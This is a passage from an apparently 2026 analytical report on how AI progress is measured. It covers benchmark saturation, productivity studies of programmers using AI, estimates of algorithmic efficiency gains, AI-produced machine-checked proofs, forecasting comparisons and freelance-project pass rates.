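A test can be valid and still become useless for comparing the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models score close to the highest level anyone has reached and their scores are too close together to separate reliably. To measure this on 60 text benchmarks, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

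saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

The result is near 1 when the top five models' scores are within the margin of error of each other and near 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or above as high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those reached at least 0.9.

The figure of "nearly half" depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. Test sizes ranged from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and to keep the largest tests from dominating, they treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 93% on 10,000 questions. With √n, the standard error is 3.4 points and saturation is 0.70, just inside the high category. With the real n, the standard error is 0.34 points, so the two models are about six standard errors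 apart and easy to distinguish. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the real n, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five categories. Using the real n can only lower saturation scores, so by ordinary statistics the share of saturated benchmarks is probably well below half.

The measure also doesn't require high scores. Five models stuck at 20% would count as saturated, although Akhtar and colleagues would prefer to call that stagnation.

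Tests written by experts seem to take longer to saturate. They were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age, and some, such as ARC-AGI, still separated the leading models when the group collected its data. But crowdsourced tests are older on average, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the experts. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but the sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to show much. Larger tests were less saturated, though part of that difference comes from the formula itself.

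### When a test hides progress

A saturated test makes progress look slower than it is. In the formula that gave each ImageNet model a single level of skill, if all questions are equally hard, raising a model's skill from 1 to 2 lifts its score from 84% to 98%. Raising it from 2 to 3 lifts the score only to 99.9%. Faulty questions also lower the highest score a model can reach. On SWE-bench Verified, a perfect programmer might score only about 84%, so models at 80% may have had only about 4 points left to gain.

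The last few percentage points of accuracy can matter a lot in practice. Suppose a job has ten steps, the model can't recover from an error, and errors at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 35% of the jobs without a mistake (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes about 90% of them. So a 9-point gain on a test of single steps would turn a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Real agents can notice and fix some of their errors, so the difference would normally be smaller.

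Sometimes a test leaves little room for higher scores because models have mastered the task, which Akhtar and colleagues consider a good outcome. School arithmetic may be an example. But the scores alone don't show whether models have mastered the task or the test is too small or too easy to reveal the remaining differences between them. Weak evaluation can therefore understate progress as well as exaggerate it.

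### Programmers who use AI

Measuring the work of people who use machine learning systems shows more directly whether the systems have become useful. Most of the evidence is about programmers, because their tools keep detailed records.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed randomised trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a random subset of developers an early assistant that suggested code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. A later randomised trial by Becker and colleagues found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025. Both studies tested tools that developers have since replaced.

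In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) per engineer. The company later opened its records to outside researchers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests per month before the announcement and 44.3 at the end of the period, 2.09 times as many.

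Other things changed at the company in those months, so the group used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 times. The group's main estimate for the level of AI use in April 2026 was 1.46 times. That is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start. Averaged over the whole period since adoption, the simplest model gave an effect of 42%, while two stricter ones gave 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers think the stricter models understate an effect that grows with use.

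The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If the new code were much worse, one would also expect more pull requests that undo earlier ones, but their share didn't rise. But the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI program rose from about 19% to 84%. Some faults take months to surface, so He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality. They also regard the company as close to a best case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain was just 12% and not statistically significant.

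### More code, fewer extra products

Pull requests are still far from useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from the first lines to the finished product. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows their estimates of output with all the tools combined, as a multiple of output without them. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

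| Measure | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose 180% and releases 30%. This comparison is slightly unfair to AI. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the most independent agents can't publish releases themselves, so the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for them. Without those agents, commits rose about 140%, which is still far more than releases did.

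Demirer and colleagues explain it with the idea of a weak link: each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that one can't replace the other at all. For a single stage, with equal weight on both, this gives

output = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the AI-assisted output of the previous stage and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling X raises output by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26% as long as H stays the same.

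They also counted new apps on four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen on three of them and changed little on the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, which may be where much of the benefit goes. Counting releases can also understate output, because a team that publishes once a month and puts twice as much into each version still has the same release count.

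### Weak models, weak tests or slow organisations

The gap between code and releases could mean that models are worse at programming than their scores suggest. This explanation fits the small gain in older repositories, where the code may be harder to understand, although those repositories also use older technology. According to Eastwood, Demirer thinks some bottlenecks exist because people have to do certain tasks that AI is bad at.

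Coding benchmarks could also be accurate but cover too little. SWE-bench, for example, doesn't test whether a model can decide what to build or judge whether a change is worth maintaining. A model could fix issues as well as its score indicates and still leave undone most of the work of turning a fix into a product. Treating that score as a measure of "software engineering" would be the same mistake that Raji and colleagues found with "visual understanding".

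Good evidence suggests that organisations are slow, too. At the company with the doubling target, a developer's output jumped by only about 12% when they started using AI, and took about nine months of use to double. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5 while pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, so each reviewer had about twice the load. But the models also improved while people were learning to use them. The researchers tried to estimate the effect of three major model releases, but a fake release date in August 2025 produced an equally large "effect", so they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of more practice.

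All three explanations are probably partly true. None of them implies that the gap measures how inflated benchmark scores are, since most of the gap would remain even if scores for writing code were perfectly accurate.

### Bottlenecks and superintelligence

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader argument from such bottlenecks in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting as independent superintelligent beings. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine how quickly AI affects society. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials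 that take years. Kapoor and his co-authors also ask how regulators and researchers could make trials faster.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents had written. If the gap is real, benchmarks will overstate general progress even when every score is correct, because models improve fastest on tasks that are easy to grade. But one early test is weak evidence that the gap is growing. To show that, they will need to repeat the test with newer models, as they plan to do.

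In a Substack note, Narayanan cites programming as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people and ship software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that falls between well-defined tasks, because work that is hard to specify is hard to hand over to AI.

The main reply is that human work is a bottleneck only while AI can't do it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the view behind this reply, which is that AI will soon automate most of the research that improves AI, produce systems better than any person at nearly every mental task, and change the world very soon afterwards, rather than over decades as electricity did. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss this view. The weak-link formula is consistent with it, because the 26% ceiling applies only if human effort stays fixed.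 If AI also does the reviewing and planning, H rises along with X and the ceiling disappears.

The company with the doubling target eased a bottleneck by moving most of its code review to AI programs in less than a year, without waiting for a slow change in the profession. Nobody has measured whether those programs review as well as people. But two generations of tools have so far done little to close the gap between code and releases. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought those gains to about 140% and 30%, so releases still grew only about a fifth to a quarter as much as commits. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' view of the tools in use up to early 2026. It is much weaker evidence about systems that could do every stage of the job, though even with such systems, clinical trials would still take time because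 patients' bodies take time to respond.

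## How much progress comes from computing power and how much from better algorithms

Many of the gains shrank or vanished in the re-tests, yet language models can do far more than they could ten years ago. One explanation is that developers train them with vastly more computing power. Another is that a few new ideas worked very well, even if most did not. Researchers have tried to measure how much each contributed, usually with benchmarks.

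### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the two contributions in one number:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Algorithmic efficiency is how much each operation achieves compared with an older method. If physical compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold. A developer still using the old method would need 12 times as many operations as a year earlier to match the new result. After three years at these rates, effective compute would be 1,728 times as large, with a factor of 64 from physical compute and 27 from algorithms.

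According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending about 2.5-fold, so the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Its conservative estimate for effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, is tenfold growth a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives annual growth of fivefold for physical compute and two- to sixfold for efficiency.

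Researchers can estimate physical compute from a model's size and the amount of training data, without a benchmark. Efficiency is harder to measure. They usually pick a score that an old model reached and measure how much less compute a later model needs to reach it. If the later model needs half as much, efficiency has doubled.

### Image recognition

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) counts the operations needed to train later networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet scored 79.1% on ImageNet's looser, top-five measure. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, reached that score with 44 times fewer operations, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Over the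 same period, Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, would have cut the cost of training by a factor of 11.

Hernandez and Brown also estimated early on that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used for the largest training runs by a 25-fold improvement in efficiency.

The 44-fold figure depends on small choices. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through the data, but its accuracy barely changed after the first 62. If its designers had stopped there, the figure would have been 30-fold. A smoother schedule for lowering the learning rate often made the later networks look two to four times more efficient.

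Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates progress overall. The later networks' designers were aiming for high final accuracy rather than trying to match AlexNet with little computation. The method also leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier systems, because none of them had reached its score. But Hernandez and Brown studied only tasks on which everyone agreed that progress had been large, so the rates they found may not apply to other tasks.

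### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 instead of training the models again. They compared the models by their loss on held-out text, mostly from Wikipedia. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the loss is

L = average of −log(probability given to the word that actually came next)

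A lower loss means better predictions. They then fitted a formula of this kind:

L = A / (N × e^(a × years))^α + B / (D × e^(b × years))^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The constants a and b measure how quickly better methods reduce the parameters and the text, respectively, needed to reach a given loss. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year.

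Ho and colleagues extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and estimated a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while physical compute grew roughly a million-fold. They also directly estimated how much each factor contributed to the fall in loss, attributing 60–95% to scaling up models and data and 5–40% to algorithms.

The 22,000-fold estimate is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues did not observe a saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes the effect of better methods hard to separate from that of size. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

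### A few changes account for most of the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with individual improvements. The most important was the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models. Its attention mechanism lets each word in a passage draw directly on other words, while the older LSTM reads the text in order and keeps a running summary.

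The first experiments trained small models with one improvement removed at a time. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, because the improvements' benefits overlap. Adding other papers' estimates for untested changes raised the total to a factor of about 76, which is still about 290 times too small to explain the overall gain.

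Most of the missing gain appeared when they trained larger models. If an LSTM's error falls with compute C as C^(−a), and a transformer's falls faster, as C^(−b), then

compute saved by the transformer ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

With invented values of a = 0.075 and b = 0.1, the saving grows as C^0.25, so 10,000 times more compute makes the saving ten times larger. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower error.

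Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the amount of compute that large models used in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. Another 3.7-fold gain comes from "Chinchilla scaling", the 2022 finding that developers should increase model size and training text at the same rate, instead of putting most of the extra compute into size. Everything else contributes a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the first two make up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

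That split depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformers in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. An earlier version of the analysis put the total at 6,930, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still quotes. Ho and colleagues modeled the transformer's advantage as nearly constant across scales and estimated it at only 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both designs, but they point out that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings could therefore reduce the 352 figure.

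Progress can't be divided neatly between compute and algorithms if the value of a better algorithm grows with compute. Suppose extra compute alone would improve a system by 1 point and a new design alone would improve it by 1 point, but together they improve it by 10. The other 8 points come from the combination and can't be credited to either one alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this objection to the usual formula for effective compute, which assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale.

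The yearly rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

### Re-testing changes to the transformer

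Researchers have also proposed many changes to the transformer itself. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of them in the same code, starting from a standard transformer with 223 million parameters. They used the same hyperparameters for nearly every version and, where they could, kept either the parameter count or the number of operations roughly equal. They measured each model's loss on held-out web text, then trained it further on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and they trained separate models for translation.

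Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. By a count of the published results, 15 of 51 versions ended with a lower loss than the standard transformer's 1.838, but only eight were lower by more than 0.02. Five of those eight were variants of the gated linear unit, a small change that multiplies two signals inside each layer. The other three added many parameters but used only some of them for each word. RMS normalisation, a simpler way of rescaling the signals between layers, gave a smaller gain and made training faster.

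Using the same hyperparameters for every method can handicap a new one, as the optimizer re-tests showed. Narang and colleagues checked this for one design, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 other configurations. The best reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182 after the same amount of training. One case can't rule out the problem for other designs, but they argue that a really useful change should not need delicate tuning. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the study's code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

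Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the 2021 study with 19 newer changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters. Their standard model already included a gated linear unit and RMS normalisation, two changes that had worked in 2021 and had since become normal practice. They estimate that about five of the changes in the 2021 study brought a meaningful improvement.

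Each model's score was its average across 12 benchmarks, and three runs of the standard model with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Six of the new changes seemed to help. Only two remained statistically significant after correcting for 19 comparisons, and the better one added 0.9 points. Models with the other change failed to train at 3 billion parameters on all three seeds tried.

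This test was strict, so some of the other changes probably do help a little. Zhao and colleagues trained seven promising versions at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the standard model by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They trained the standard model only once at this size, so an unusually poor run could have exaggerated all seven gains, but the gaps are several times the variation they measured at the smaller size. Re-tests at this scale could also miss ideas that help only in much larger models.

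### Fast progress from a few ideas

A field can improve quickly even if most of its new methods do little. Suppose that of 50 new methods, 45 have no effect, four make training 1.3 times as efficient and one makes it ten times as efficient. Re-testing them would show that 90% have no effect. But a developer who uses the other five gets a gain of 1.3⁴ × 10, or about 29-fold, if their benefits multiply. If physical compute has also grown a thousandfold, effective compute has grown about 29,000-fold.

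The actual pattern seems similar, with the transformer as the large gain and optimizers such as Muon among the small ones. It also fits the stable rankings on ImageNet, where later models combined several real improvements with larger networks and longer training.

The few good ideas can still be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues note that an idea whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment. If so, a laboratory with little compute may discard it, even with well-tuned baselines and enough random seeds.

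### The falling price of a score

Another measure of efficiency is the cost of using a model that reaches a given score. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this cost has been falling about 13-fold a year. For the research group Epoch AI, Roodman tracked the lowest cost of reaching various scores over three years on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 per question.

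Prices fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold). They fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

The 13-fold figure includes changes in profit margins as well as better chips and algorithms. Investor subsidies may also keep prices low, as a reader commented under the article, although a constant subsidy would not make them fall faster. Developers can also reduce the price per question by spending more on training to make a model cheaper to run, for example by training a small model for longer or on a larger model's answers.

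*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that removes some of these effects by covering only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and adjusting for better hardware. In that estimate, the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond falls by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

Some estimates for algorithms alone are much higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. The top of that range matches *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an online post about how quickly later models match an existing ability with less training compute. Catching up can take less compute partly because a later developer can train on the stronger model's answers without having to develop that model. Extrapolating from short time spans can also produce absurd rates. *A Rosetta Stone for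 AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless calculation could turn a fivefold saving in one month into an improvement of 5¹² times a year.

The table converts the main estimates to yearly rates.

| Source | What stays fixed | What falls | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | Training compute | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on held-out text | Training compute | 2.1-fold |
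| Ho and colleagues | Loss on held-out text | Training compute | 2.7-fold |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | GPQA Diamond score | Price of use, adjusted for hardware | 3.2-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Scores on five benchmarks | Price of use | 13-fold |

### How faulty tests would bias the estimates

All these estimates treat equal scores as equal performance, so they are wrong if the same score becomes easier to reach for some other reason. This happens when newer models have seen more leaked questions or had more practice. In the experiment that gave every model the same practice, the apparent improvement in training efficiency shrank to about a sixth of its original size. This is a serious problem for estimates based on question-and-answer benchmarks, including the price estimates.

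Better training data makes this harder to judge. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with data sets from the same period to see which had improved results more. On what they call a naive reading, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points out that Qwen3 learned from large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to raise benchmark scores, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Some of that material teaches useful skills and some mainly raises test scores, but efficiency estimates count both effects as progress.

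Other faults make progress look slower. Measuring progress by a fixed old score leaves out what newer models can do beyond it. Counting operations leaves out engineering that makes the same operations run faster or cheaper, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats as equally important for cost.

Loss on held-out text avoids some of these problems. Measuring it requires no answer format or grading program, and training on multiple-choice questions should do little to help a model predict the text of a Wikipedia article. Gundlach and colleagues also trained their own models for their main experiments, so those comparisons don't depend on what companies put in their training data. These advantages make estimates of two- to threefold a year more credible than 60-fold.

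Published losses are also imperfect, because a model may have seen the test articles during training and papers prepare the text differently. Ho and colleagues concede that researchers may have adopted more favourable procedures over time, but they think the improvement is too large for that to explain. A rough calculation supports them. Even if loss falls only as C^(−0.05), where C is compute (the slow rate mentioned in connection with optimizers), faulty testing would have to make the newer models' losses 39% too low to create a false 22,000-fold gain.

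Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Across the model versions that Narang and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between loss and task performance was 0.87 for language understanding but 0.69 for question answering. Zhao and colleagues found a much larger mismatch when they replaced the usual attention formula with sigmoid attention. The model's loss was only 2.4% higher than the standard model's, but its average benchmark score was 16 points lower.

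## Evidence of progress that does not rest on the disputed tests

All the efficiency estimates in the previous section depend on a score or a loss, so anyone who distrusts the tests can distrust the estimates too. The main reply is that some recent results don't depend on those tests. In November 2026, for example, AI systems proved several mathematical statements that people had been trying to prove for decades. Poorly tuned baselines, lucky seeds and leaked answers can't explain those proofs.

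### Conditions for independent evidence

Evidence of this kind should meet three conditions. First, the correct answer must not have existed when the system produced its own, or at least must not have been in its training data or within reach of its tools, which rules out leakage. Second, someone or something independent of the developer must check the result, which rules out generous grading. Third, the standard of comparison must come from outside the experiment, such as a problem that experts had failed to solve or a forecast by professionals, which rules out comparison with a baseline that the researchers neglected to tune.

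A result that meets these conditions could still be due to chance. As on any benchmark, how likely that is depends on the size of the difference and the number of trials. Meeting the conditions also doesn't show which part of a system caused the improvement.

### Open problems with machine-checked proofs

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Since 1965, programs have computed it with the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about N log N operations for N samples. Whether that logarithm was necessary remained an open question until November 2026, when OpenAI answered it for linear circuits, a standard theoretical model in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains the result. For any small ε above zero, the least possible number of steps satisfies

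c × N × (log N)^(1/2) ≤ steps ≤ C × N × (log N)^(1/2 + ε)

where c and C are constants. The upper limit shows that the FFT isn't optimal in this model. The lower limit shows that no circuit can do much better than the new one, and it was the harder kind of result to get, because it has to cover every possible circuit. Earlier proofs that N log N steps were necessary all restricted the circuits in some way. One from 1973 assumed that no constant in the circuit was larger than one.

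OpenAI's result meets all three conditions. Nobody had the answer, so it can't have leaked. The result was compared with the best that specialists had managed in half a century. Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, verified both limits. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim, but this statement is short, and Maier found that it matches the paper. A blogger called Ikesan also rebuilt the formal proof in about four hours and found no unfinished steps or added assumptions. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement to 1/3, the check failed, as it should.

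The result is good evidence of mathematical ability but will hardly change any software. In Maier's example of a signal with a million samples, the logarithm is about 20 and its square root is roughly 4.5, so a flawless program would run at most four or five times as fast. The model also leaves out the time spent moving data, which is much of the running time in practice.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable measures how much the polynomial's value changes, on average, when that variable flips. Under the conjecture, at least one variable must have an influence above a level that depends on the polynomial's degree and variance but not on the number of variables.

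This matters for quantum computing because the chance that a quantum computer outputs "yes" after reading its input T times is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can simulate it by reading the most influential bit of the input, then the next, until no remaining bit has much influence. By then the polynomial is nearly constant, so the ordinary computer can predict the answer for most inputs. If the conjecture holds, this takes few enough steps that a quantum computer can't have an exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about random inputs.

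A start-up called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, had not yet worked through the proof but gave two reasons for believing it: Lean had certified it, and other experts had gone through it and understood it. The certificate matters here because an earlier attempt at a proof, which Aaronson had blogged about in 2019, turned out to be wrong.

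Specialists had tried hard to prove this conjecture. Some had built their research programmes around it, and a group at Stanford had settled the quantum question in a special case only three months earlier. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the whole conjecture given some more years. The AI system was therefore faster than the experts on this problem, but the result does not show that it can do mathematics they couldn't.

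The models had read all the relevant papers, and PSI credits the proof's main ideas partly to earlier mathematicians, but the experts had read the same papers without finding the proof. In another case, a system that only repeated the opinions in its training text would have been wrong. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω is 2. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4.

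The ability isn't limited to one company either. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. The conjecture is that a formula called the permanent has no efficient arithmetic circuit. The two proofs give different lower limits on the circuit's size.

A machine-checked proof doesn't by itself show that a model can find new proofs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. The translation was a large and useful piece of work, but mathematicians had published the proof in the 1990s, so it is weak evidence of that ability.

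### Forecasts of events that had not happened

Forecasts avoid leaks because nobody knows the answer when the forecaster makes the prediction. The prediction site Metaculus compares AI forecasting programs, or bots, with ten professional forecasters on the same questions. The table, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), gives the score of a team of the ten best bots relative to the professionals. Zero would mean both teams did equally well.

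| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but this doesn't show that the teams are equally good. By a rough calculation, the gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could really be 6 points better. The evidence that the bots have improved is stronger, because the gap shrank by almost 20 points between spring 2025 and summer 2026, more than three times the standard error of that change.

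The bot team also has an advantage because it consists of the bots at the top of the leaderboard, some of which got there by luck. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.1 points below the professionals. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. But Metaculus also used a team of the ten best bots in 2025, and that team lost badly, so selecting the top bots can't explain much of the improvement.

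A second comparison meets the conditions less well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to adjust for differences between those questions and later ones, using a method it says becomes less reliable over time. The systems also receive the current prediction-market price for some questions, so they can do well on those by staying close to it.

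Researchers can test weather models in the same way. They can compare a model's forecast with the path a hurricane actually took, and check whether it was more accurate than the official forecast, an outside standard that people rely on for their safety. But forecasts for the same storm tend to be wrong together, so a fair comparison needs many storms.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary work. It uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, most of them past work bought from freelancers. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and three people then compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if at least two of them think that a reasonable client would accept its work and that the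 work is at least as good as the professional's.

Here the answers did exist, but 230 of the projects are private, and a web search doesn't find any of the descriptions. Judges who are independent of the AI developers assess the work against that of an experienced professional. The table shows how the pass rate has risen. Its figures come from Mazeika and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and, for the last three systems, Anthropic.

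| System | Developer | Projects passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | Butterfly Effect | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 15.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | about 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | about 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Anthropic | 41.3 |

With 240 projects, the standard error at 41.3% is about 3 points, so the rise is too large to be due to chance, but the 2-point difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could be.

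Better models account for only part of the rise. Before testing GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety also improved the set-up around them. Each agent got a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised its work until the work was good enough or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. These changes belong under "other changed conditions" in the first section's sum.

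The judging also calls for some caution. Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work failed in 2025, and two judges who each passed a random 3% of it would have agreed about 94% of the time. The group's audit of every result that passed is more reassuring. They also expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex. Judges spent 11 minutes on average on a comparison, and some faults are easy to miss in that time. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and malformed.

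The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on four earlier models, but it was still much less accurate than people. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It did put the models in nearly the right order, so here too the ranking was more accurate than the scores. If the organisers had relied on the automated judge, they would have reported much faster progress than there was.

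### How far freelance projects represent work

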